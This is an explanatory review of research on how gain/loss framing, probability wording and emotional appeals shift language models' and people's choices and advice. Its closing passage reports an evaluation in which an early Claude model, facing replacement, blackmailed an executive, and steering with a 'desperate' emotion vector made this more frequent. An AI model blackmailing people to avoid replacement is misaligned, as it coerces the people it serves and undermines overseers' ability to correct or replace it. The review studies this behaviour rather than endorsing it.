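The cards also mostly favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, the safe program takes effect immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. Only the benefits card mentions an advantage of the gamble. A model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording would therefore read mostly reasons against it, and could switch to the safe option without becoming less sensitive to the frame.

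Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example. Its gap fell from 27 points with zero cards to 7 with four. But Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice to roughly an eighth in both cases. When nearly all choices are safe, even a large change in the odds changes the percentage very little. The cards may have narrowed the gap simply by pushing Gemini towards safe choices, which left less room for the wording to change the percentage.

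The cards also mixed the two frames, because the benefits card describes what the safe option keeps and the worst-case card describes what it loses. A model that opened both therefore saw the gain and the loss wording before choosing. In the outbreak problem, the cards give 200 people saved and 400 not saved out of 600, which rules out reading "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved". The smaller gap could partly come from removing that ambiguity, which would be better understanding rather than resistance to framing.

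None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini gambled more under loss wording when it was given more reasons against the gamble. It chose the safe option 60 percent of the time with two cards, 38 percent with three and 34 percent with four. Qwen3 moved in the same direction, but by much less.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59, while both chose it in at least 96.7 percent of runs in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, GPT-4.1's gap with cards was at most one point. The models may have been repeating a pattern from the many published copies of the disease problem, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths, perhaps because it is emotionally charged. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. The first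 would be a problem for any experiment that uses the disease problem alone, because the result might not extend to an unfamiliar decision.

The researchers had decided before most of the runs that a gap under 10 points would matter little in practice. A result met this standard if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. In the comparison that gives every topic equal weight, only two of the 18 results with cards met it, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Ten still showed a clear effect and six were inconclusive. A developer hoping to remove the framing effect by supplying more background would need to test whether this works for the particular model.

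### The students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. In decisions made after opening no more than one card, the students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. When they opened more cards, there was no clear gap. The design can't support a comparison between the students and the models, although this result looks similar to that of most of the models.

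The students never saw the mirrored versions, so the outbreak and the fund were always worded as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses. A student who avoids risk with human lives but gambles with city equipment would show a gap between gain and loss choices even if the wording had no effect. The gain scenarios also always came first, so tiredness or boredom could have changed the later choices.

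The students' freedom to choose their own number of cards makes matters worse. They opened at most one card in 28 percent of the gain decisions and in 54 percent of the loss decisions. The group with few cards therefore contains many hurried choices from the end of the survey. People who open four cards may also be more careful to begin with, in which case their smaller gap reflects who they are and not what they read. (An earlier experiment by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger, which tracked what people looked up in the disease problem, found no difference in search between the two frames, even where the frame changed their choices.)

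Pooling the students' choices regardless of the number of cards avoids the problem of self-selection. The students chose the safe option in 266 of 396 decisions (67 percent) under gain wording and 221 of 396 (56 percent) under loss wording. The effect of wording on this 11-point gap still can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. The gap is smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the students always had cards available, so the study can't show whether these models are more or less easily swayed than people.

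### A shift that the choices hide

A model can also be sensitive to wording without changing its choice. Jev, TypeSafe AI's program for making quick decisions, returns a probability for each option instead of a written answer, and chooses the most probable one. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested it on a version of the classic problem and on an edited one in the week before 6 October 2026, in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*.

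On the classic version, loss wording raised the average probability Jev gave to the gamble by about 34 points but rarely changed its choice. Jev chose the sure option in every run under gain wording and in 97 percent of runs under loss wording, while the share of people choosing it fell from 72 to 22 percent. Jev's choices changed so little because the gamble's probability was close to zero under gain wording and rarely passed 50 percent under loss wording. A company that acted on the probabilities, for instance by sending uncertain cases to a person, would treat the two wordings very differently.

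In the edited version, Jev chose the sure option every time, and loss wording lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by about 11 points, whereas it makes people more likely to gamble. A general tendency to take risks when facing losses should have appeared in both versions. Jev's human-like response may depend on the classic wording or on some other detail that the edit changed.

### When the payoffs change sign

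Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, including six intermediate training snapshots from the Olmo 3 family, and 360 people in the United States. They presented three pairs of options in gain and loss versions, and either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice.

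The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely followed the rule of picking the highest average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat had correlations below 0.5 and changed their choices more when the odds were given as a list of past payoffs. People's correlation with the rule was only 0.14. None of the leading commercial models closely resembled people, and the best match, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.42. Ge and colleagues report that the reasoning models were insensitive to framing, the conversational models were highly sensitive, and people were considerably less sensitive than the conversational models.

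The appendix shows what "framing" means here. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500, while the loss version offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The two versions describe different outcomes, because a person who takes the sure option ends up 3,500 richer in the first and 3,500 poorer in the second.

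A true redescription would keep the final outcomes the same. For example, one could give the person 5,000 and then have her choose between a certain loss of 1,500 and a 20 percent chance of losing it all. Her options would still be a certain 3,500 or an 80 percent chance of 5,000, but they would now be described as losses.

The difference changes what a sensible chooser should do. In the gain version, the gamble pays 4,000 on average, more than the sure 3,500. In the loss version, it loses 4,000 on average, more than the sure loss of 3,500. Someone who follows the average payoff must therefore take the gamble in the gain version and refuse it in the loss version. Changing choices between versions can be correct here, whereas in the disease problem it is evidence of a framing effect.

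Ge and colleagues' measure of frame consistency takes this into account:

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of choices that go to one particular option, such as the gamble. A chooser scores 1 by reversing completely when the sign changes. For the pair above, the formula gives these scores:

| Chooser | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
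| Follows the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Plays safe on gains, takes risks on losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Crowd that splits evenly both times | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second chooser shows the pattern that prospect theory predicts for this kind of change, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. The measure can't distinguish this pattern from following the average payoff. In the 1981 results for the disease problem, people chose the gamble 28 percent of the time under gain wording and 78 percent under loss wording. The formula gives them a consistency of 1 − |0.28 − 0.22| = 0.94, so it would score this well-known framing effect as almost perfect consistency.

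This also undermines the claim that people are less sensitive to framing than conversational models. Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as a single chooser, so disagreement among them can look like consistency. For odds stated outright, the model the researchers fitted to the human data describes choices about losses as close to random. If people split evenly on losses, their score can't fall below 0.5, however they choose on gains. A conversational model that consistently avoided the gamble in both versions would score 0. A tendency to pick the first option would also lower a model's score, because the formula compares the two versions with the options in the same order. Ge and colleagues found that order strongly influenced the conversational models, so part of their apparent sensitivity to framing may be sensitivity to order.

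The study's prospect-theory estimates can't establish whether the reasoning models' choices have the same cause as people's. For GPT-5.1 with the odds stated outright, the main estimate of σ is 0.87, which implies the human curve, with caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. The confidence interval in the appendix runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the main estimate and implies the opposite curve. An alternative version of the theory also gives a σ of 1.33. Either curve, combined with its matching estimate of γ, predicts choosing the option with the better average payoff in all three pairs, so three pairs are too few to tell the curves apart.

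The remaining result is useful, but it concerns a different ability. When a gain becomes a loss of the same size, the reasoning models recalculate and choose accordingly, while the conversational models often don't. That skill could also help when the same outcomes are described differently, since working out 600 − 400 = 200 shows that the two versions of the disease problem match. But it might not help much, because the sure option and the gamble in that problem have the same average outcome, so something other than the calculation, possibly the wording, has to decide between them.

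Reasoning models may well resist gain-loss wording, but Ge and colleagues didn't test that. Chandramouli and Gernand relied on Ge and colleagues' result when they left reasoning models out. The existing mirrored scenarios would be a suitable test, preferably without the cards and with "exactly" in both wordings.

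## Advice that changes with the way a probability is stated

Few people ever have to choose between programs for an epidemic, but many patients choose a treatment after hearing its odds. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), together with Amos Tversky, studied such a choice in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and could have either surgery or radiation. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would still be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died:

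| Stage | Surgery (alive / dead) | Radiation (alive / dead) |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

Surgery kills some patients early but saves more in the long run than radiation does. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation when they read the survival figures and 44 percent when they read the mortality figures. They found that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients. According to *Puzzle*, a page on Statistics.com, physicians' support for surgery fell from 84 percent with the survival figures to 50 percent with the mortality figures.

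McNeil and colleagues thought the mortality figures made the immediate danger of surgery stand out because the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Describing the outcomes as deaths pushed people away from surgery, the option with the early risk, whereas in the disease problem it pushed them towards the gamble.

Some of the effect may come from misreading. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a larger shift, with 81.3 percent choosing surgery under survival wording and 20.0 percent under mortality wording. But the mortality version lists running totals, and some students added them up (10 + 32 + 66) and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead of the totals in a later experiment, the framing effect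 disappeared. The effect may also be weaker in real clinics. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, followed 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians and found no significant link between the framing of outcomes and the treatment chosen. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

### One probability, two sentences

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) studied this question in language models with a set of test prompts called FrameBench-HPS. Each prompt contains a single probability, so there are no running totals to misread. The prompts are based on 240 scenarios, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. The researchers selected and edited these scenarios from a larger pool drafted by GPT-5. Each scenario appears at each of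 four probabilities of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) in neutral, gain and loss wording, which makes 2,880 prompts.

In one of them, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's startup and asks what she should do. The two versions differ only in that the gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome" and the loss version gives "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome". The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5, and add a brief explanation.

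Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4 percent. It switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 42 of them (0.63 percent). All the other changes, 98.1 percent of the total, involved "uncertain":

| Gain version | Loss version | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | | 129 |
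| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 |

In the first two rows, the loss version produced the less favourable advice. The 129 changes in the third row must have gone the other way, because no other combinations remain. About 94 percent of the changes involving "uncertain" therefore went in the direction one would expect from people, with less favourable advice in the loss version.

These models would look almost immune to framing if we counted only outright reversals. But the difference between "uncertain" and "no" can decide what the person with the savings does, since she has reason to find out more after hearing "uncertain" and to stop after hearing "no".

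The shift was largest when success was unlikely. At a 20 percent chance of success, loss wording raised the average risk rating by 0.54 points on the five-point scale, but at 80 percent it added only 0.11. Perhaps a model treats "an 80% chance that it will not" as a strong warning but gives little weight to "a 20% chance that it will not." Zhang and colleagues didn't test why the effect shrinks.

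The models also differed a good deal:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct yes-no reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

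GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, raises the average. The other six average about 27 percent. All seven were behind the best models of October 2026, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are recent enough that one can't dismiss the result as a fault of early chatbots.

### Is it more than chance?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent when one answer was to the gain wording and the other to the loss wording. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between the gain and loss wordings.

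Making the prompts conversational hardly changed the three models' average rate, which was 36.8 percent with the original prompts for these scenarios and 34.2 percent with the conversational ones. With the conversational prompts, the rates were 56.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 32.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 7.1 percent is an average over all three models, so it isn't clear how far Gemini's 14.1 percent exceeds that model's own random variation.

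### Probability canonicalization

Zhang and colleagues' most successful remedy was to change the prompt before the model reads it. They call this probability canonicalization, and it works as follows:

1. Find the statement of probability in the user's message, such as a 40 percent chance that the investment will not turn out well.
2. Calculate the complement, here 100 − 40 = 60 percent.
3. Replace the statement with a standard sentence that gives both numbers, always with the good outcome first: a 60 percent probability of a positive outcome and a 40 percent probability of no positive outcome.
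4. Send the message to the model with everything else unchanged.

The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, and the difference in risk ratings practically vanished.

After step 3, the gain and loss versions of a scenario are the same text, so the result doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. The remaining 6.7 percent is about what repeated answers to one prompt would produce. A developer can use this method to remove the problem whenever a program can find the probability and calculate its complement, which is easy with a template and harder with a rambling message that mentions several risks.

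A second remedy was an added instruction telling the model to identify both probabilities itself and to base its advice on them and on the facts, whatever the phrasing. This "frame-robust" prompt reduced the rate only to 22.8 percent. These models can easily subtract 40 from 100, so the difficulty is probably in using the result, or in ignoring the original sentence once they have it.

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman described the same solution, which is to convert every version of a problem into one standard form, or "canonical representation", so that the wording can't affect the choice. They pointed out that human vision does this automatically, which is why a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and round, but that people don't do it with decisions.

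Advice can be consistent and still be bad, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They report how often the two recommendations agree after canonicalization, but not whether the models settle on the more hopeful or the more cautious one. In people, giving both numbers doesn't necessarily produce a compromise. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who read survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, chose surgery more often than those who read only mortality figures. Putting the good outcome first might also tilt a model's answer, and nobody has yet tested the reverse order.

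### No people gave advice

Three people rated 140 pairs of the models' answers without knowing which wording had produced which answer. They rated the answers to loss wording as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and steering the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23). This confirms that readers can see the shift, which also appears in the models' own risk scores. But the judges never said what they would have advised, so the study has no human baseline and can't show whether a friend or a financial adviser would change their advice more or less than GPT-5 does.

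The lung cancer study can't serve as the human comparison, because its participants chose between two treatments for themselves and had no "uncertain" option, while the models advised someone else about a single action. *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) compared models' recommendations with clinicians' on vignettes involving ten biases, and a similar comparison would be possible here. Human advisers would need to answer the same prompts with the same three options, and to see the second version of a scenario only after they had forgotten the first. Until then, the evidence supports only the weak claim that negative wording makes an option less attractive to both people and models.

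### Why Gemini wavers here

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing in simple gambles, but here it changed its advice in almost a third of comparisons. The findings don't conflict, because Ge and colleagues changed the payoffs by turning gains into losses, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the description. It is still odd that the model did so well on the first task but poorly on the second. There are several possible reasons, but no one has tested them.

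The simplest explanation is that the gambles had payoffs and these scenarios mostly don't. A model can multiply 5,000 by 80 percent and compare the result with 3,500, but the startup prompt doesn't give the size of the possible profit or loss. Tversky and Kahneman noted that anyone who ranks options by their average payoff is safe from framing, even without converting the options to a standard form. That protection depends on knowing the payoffs. If this explanation is right, adding amounts to the scenarios should make Gemini's advice more consistent.

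The option to answer "uncertain" may also matter, since Ge and colleagues' gambles required a choice. Gemini almost never switched between "yes" and "no", and its risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points under loss wording. But its confidence ratings differed by 1.57 points on average between the two versions, more than twice the difference for any other model. The wording may therefore have had little effect on Gemini's assessment of the risk but a large effect on whether it gave a definite answer.

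Gemini may also be sensitive to the form of a question in general. Of the three leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, Gemini moved furthest from the average-payoff rule when a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, and asking for an explanation affected it in much the same way as conversational models. The drop from 32.6 to 14.1 percent under conversational wording would be consistent with this sensitivity, though the second figure comes from only 32 of the 240 scenarios.

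### What a choice of words gives away

So far this section has treated any change in advice as an error. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie dispute that in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. They accept that "20 percent die" and "80 percent survive" are logically equivalent, meaning that if one is true, so is the other. But they argue that a listener also learns something from the speaker's choice of wording, because speakers don't choose at random.

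Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a patient thinks a treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. Doctors mention the survival rate 80 percent of the time when a treatment is better than usual and 40 percent of the time when it is worse. Otherwise they mention the mortality rate. By Bayes' rule:

P(better | doctor mentions survival) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

P(better | doctor mentions mortality) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

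The patient would be right to feel more hopeful after hearing about survival, because a speaker's choice of wording can convey relevant information. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they propose a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if the listener learns nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them, and only then is it irrational to respond to them differently.

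Their experiments suggest that speakers do leak information in this way. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black, 83 percent described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36 percent did so if it had five. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Listeners pick up on this too. Participants more often used the cup that had started full when asked to put "a half-empty cup" on the table than when asked for "a half-full cup".

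Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leakage matters in choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. One result from the disease problem is suggestive: 81 percent of people who preferred the sure program described it in terms of lives saved, against 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. The case for leakage is stronger when a single option is described by a single proportion, as in most of Zhang and colleagues' prompts. A user who writes that her investment has a 40 percent chance of not working out may well be having doubts that a sensible friend would notice.

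That argument excuses some of the models' behaviour, but probably not most of it. It justifies a shift in a certain direction but gives little reason to expect one of a particular size. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice almost three times as often as Qwen3-VL-235B on the same prompts, so at least one of them must be inferring too much or too little from the wording. The changes under the frame-robust prompt are even harder to justify. The models were explicitly told to disregard the phrasing, so they had no reason to read anything into it, but their advice still changed in 22.8 percent of comparisons.

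If the user's wording reveals that she is inclined against the investment, a model that answers "no" may only be repeating her own opinion. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes simulated consultations in which patients' slanted descriptions of their problem led models towards the incorrect diagnosis the patient preferred. The wording may also be someone else's. If the user copied "a 60% chance" from the startup's brochure, it reflects the seller's preference, and a model that takes it as a sign of promise is responding as the seller would like.

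## Emotional wording

The framing effects described so far came from fairly dry wording. But people also write to models when they are frightened or under pressure, and research on how models respond tends to conflate three different things.

Emotional framing, as in the "Mad Cow" articles, states the same facts in charged words. An emotional appeal leaves the facts unchanged and adds a sentence about the user's feelings or stakes, such as "This is very important to my career." An emotion representation is a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds to an emotion such as fear. Emotional text may activate this pattern, but researchers can also activate it directly. A finding about one of these three is only weak evidence about the other two.

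### Scoring the decision

To find out whether emotional framing changes a model's advice, a researcher needs two messages with identical facts. This made-up pair would do:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | My basement flooded twice in the past ten years. Each flood did $4,000 of damage. A pump that would prevent this costs $8,000 and lasts ten years. Should I buy it? |
| Emotional | Horrible floods hit my basement twice in the past ten years. Each nightmare did $4,000 of damage. A pump that would prevent this misery costs $8,000 and lasts ten years. Should I buy it? |

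If the next ten years resemble the last ten, the pump saves about as much as it costs, so a sensible adviser could say yes or no. This makes it easier for the wording to change the answer. If the pump cost $500, nearly every answer would be "yes" in both versions, and the test would detect only the largest effects.

The model must answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the researcher sends each version 100 times and scores the recommendation separately from the tone. Suppose that two models give these results:

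| Model | "Yes" (neutral / emotional) | Opens with sympathy (neutral / emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% / 42% | 5% / 90% |
| B | 40% / 65% | 0% / 0% |

Model A used kinder words but kept its advice, while Model B changed its advice without using kinder words. Aydin's count of emotional words would therefore wrongly rank Model A as more affected than Model B. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.07, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. Model A's gap of 2 points is well within that range, but Model B's gap of 25 points is well outside it. The researcher should also compare the shares of "uncertain" answers, where Zhang and colleagues found most of the changes in their study of probabilities, and repeat the test with many other decisions.

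Emotional appeals are harder to judge. A user who adds "I'm terrified of another flood" has told the model that a flood would cause her distress on top of the $4,000 in damage. That is a reason to buy the pump, so the model isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer. The sentence about her career is a cleaner test because it gives no reason to choose either answer.

### How feelings enter human judgment

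Psychologists describe two main ways in which feelings affect judgments of risk. The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge something by how good or bad it feels. For example, someone who dislikes nuclear power tends to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low, although these are separate questions. "Risk as feelings" is the idea that fear or dread can directly determine a choice, even against the person's own estimate of the odds. For example, a nervous flyer may choose to drive despite knowing that driving is more dangerous.

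Under the affect heuristic, the word "nightmare" would make the owner think another basement flood more likely or more damaging, whereas under risk as feelings she might buy the pump without changing her estimates. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to ask for an estimate as well as a decision. The laboratory study of "Mad Cow" by Sinaceur and colleagues fits risk as feelings better, since the name led people to set aside their own estimates of probability.

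In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then had them rate the accuracy of 20 political headlines, half of them false. For 16 of the emotions, people who felt the emotion more strongly believed the false headlines more and were worse at telling them from the true ones. These included pleasant emotions such as excitement as well as fear and hostility. On a four-point scale, the estimated accuracy rating of false headlines rose from 1.50 for people with the least negative emotion to 2.45 for those with the most. This is a correlation, so some other difference between calm and emotional people could explain it.

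Four experiments with 3,884 people tested whether relying on emotion makes people more likely to believe false headlines. Some participants were told to rely on emotion when judging the headlines and others to rely on reason, while a control group in three of the experiments got neither instruction. On a six-point scale, the emotion group rated false headlines at 2.32, the reason group at 2.23 and the control group at 2.20. Ratings of true headlines didn't clearly differ. The effect is small, and it did not appear in the fourth experiment, which recruited people through a different website. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that such a blunt instruction may also have led people to act as they thought the researchers wanted.

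None of these experiments changed the wording of a headline, so they don't test emotional framing. A comparable test for a model would be to instruct it to go with its feelings.

### Emotional appeals and test scores

Early work on language models treated emotional appeals as a way to get better answers. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that adding emotional sentences to a request could improve the models' results, and a 2024 paper made a similar claim for negative emotions. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

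*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later and more controlled test, found much smaller effects. It put a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations. A question about saving money for a vacation, for example, began with "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, all well behind the leading models of autumn 2026. Accuracy usually changed very little, and no emotion helped consistently. Stronger wording ("I am extremely afraid" instead of "I am afraid") made little further difference on the medical questions, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Results varied most on the social questions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

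For the mathematics test, Zhao and colleagues also had the questions reworded, and they added a fourth model, GPT-OSS. Averaging their figures over the six emotions gives:

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence in front | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 90.5% |

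Zhao and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing a question does more harm than adding emotion to it. However, they included a reworded version for each emotion but no neutral rewording, so their results can't distinguish the effect of new wording from the effect of emotional wording. Some rewordings may also have garbled the problem. All four models had their lowest accuracy on the "surprise" versions, between 86.7 and 88.4 percent, as would be expected if those versions contained more mistakes.

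Accuracy can also miss changes in individual answers. If an emotional sentence turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same. Zhao and colleagues suspected that gains and losses cancelled out in this way, so they trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose the most helpful of the six emotions for each question. It gave more consistent gains than any fixed emotion did on average. But choosing among six neutral sentences might have worked as well, and without that comparison the gains can't be attributed to emotion.

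Most questions in these tests have one correct answer, so emotional wording is unlikely to change a capable model's response. It can have more effect when the evidence supports either choice.

### Frightened patients with the same aneurysm

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a decision of this kind, whether to operate on an unruptured brain aneurysm. This is a bulge in an artery that hasn't burst. Surgery can prevent a rupture but has its own risks, so doctors often recommend only watching the aneurysm. The researchers took 67 real cases that a hospital's specialist team had already decided and wrote four versions of each. One was a clinician's description, and another was a neutral account by the patient. The other two added a closing statement to the patient's account, saying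 that the patient was anxious about treatment in one and about leaving the aneurysm untreated in the other. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking each received every version five times, and the researchers used the majority answer. All three were among the strongest models of early 2026, though newer ones have since overtaken them.

The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model advised to have treatment, advised not to, or left without a clear recommendation:

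| Model | Neutral patient | Anxious about treatment | Anxious about no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29 / 38 / 0 | 29 / 37 / 1 | 32 / 35 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 / 39 / 4 | 15 / 39 / 13 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Thinking | 21 / 42 / 4 | 24 / 42 / 1 | 20 / 41 / 6 |

Claude, a recent model that reasoned before answering, showed the clearest change in response to an emotional appeal. When patients feared treatment, it switched from recommending treatment to giving no clear recommendation in ten cases, and never switched the other way (p = 0.002).

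Narayan and colleagues interpret their results as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If so, a model should recommend treatment less often when users fear it and more often when they fear going without it. No model did both. Claude recommended treatment less often under either fear, GPT-5.4 shifted as predicted only under fear of going untreated, and Gemini shifted slightly in the opposite direction under both. Claude's pattern looks more like general caution towards anxious people. That caution might be defensible, because a patient's dread of surgery is a legitimate factor in a close decision, though a good doctor would probably tell the patient this instead of withholding a recommendation.

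Switching from the clinician's voice to the patient's affected Gemini's recommendations more than anxiety did. Gemini recommended treatment for 32 patients when a clinician described them and for 21 when the same patients gave a neutral account. Comparing only the clinician's description with the anxious patient's would have made the effect of point of view look like an effect of emotion.

The researchers scored tone separately, and changes in tone didn't match changes in recommendations. Gemini opened with empathy in 85 percent of its answers to patients who feared going untreated and 40 percent of its answers to those who feared treatment, yet its recommendations for the first group were almost the same as for neutral patients. GPT-5.4 never opened with empathy, but when patients feared going untreated, it recommended coiling, the less invasive procedure, for 28 of them instead of 21.

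Narayan and colleagues also report that anxiety moved the models away from the specialists' decisions in 18 cases and towards them in 10. This is weak evidence of harm. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time, even if the cases are treated as independent. The count also excludes answers without a clear recommendation, which were Claude's main reaction.

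### Anxiety scores in a chatbot

In March 2025, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues reported in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* that traumatic stories raised ChatGPT-4's self-reported anxiety. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, but not to its original level. The experiment measured the model's self-reports and didn't establish that any of its decisions changed.

The Jewish Press (2025) went beyond the paper when it wrote that the stories had affected the model's performance and intensified biases such as racism. The paper's abstract attributes effects of that kind to earlier research, and a University of Zurich news release lists the effect on performance among the open questions.

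A high score may not mean much, because "I feel tense" is a more likely continuation than "I feel relaxed" after an account of a violent attack. To show that the story affected more than the tone of the model's answers, researchers could follow it with an unrelated decision, such as the one about the pump, and compare the model's recommendations with those it makes after a dull story of the same length.

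### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for emotion inside the model instead of in its answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time of the research. As a model reads, it converts each fragment of text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers, or vector, that corresponds to each emotion:

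1. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion.
3. From each average they subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about, say, fear.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

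The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user writes that she has taken Tylenol for back pain, raising the dose to dangerous levels makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only a number has changed.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations while it was working, a method called steering. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is a twentieth of the typical size of the activations. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means the model would pick the activity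 about 77 percent of the time over one it had previously liked equally well.

Steering also changed more serious decisions. In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced, and discovers that the executive responsible for this is having an affair. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs without steering. Steering with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering with "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect can't simply come from bad feelings causing bad behaviour.

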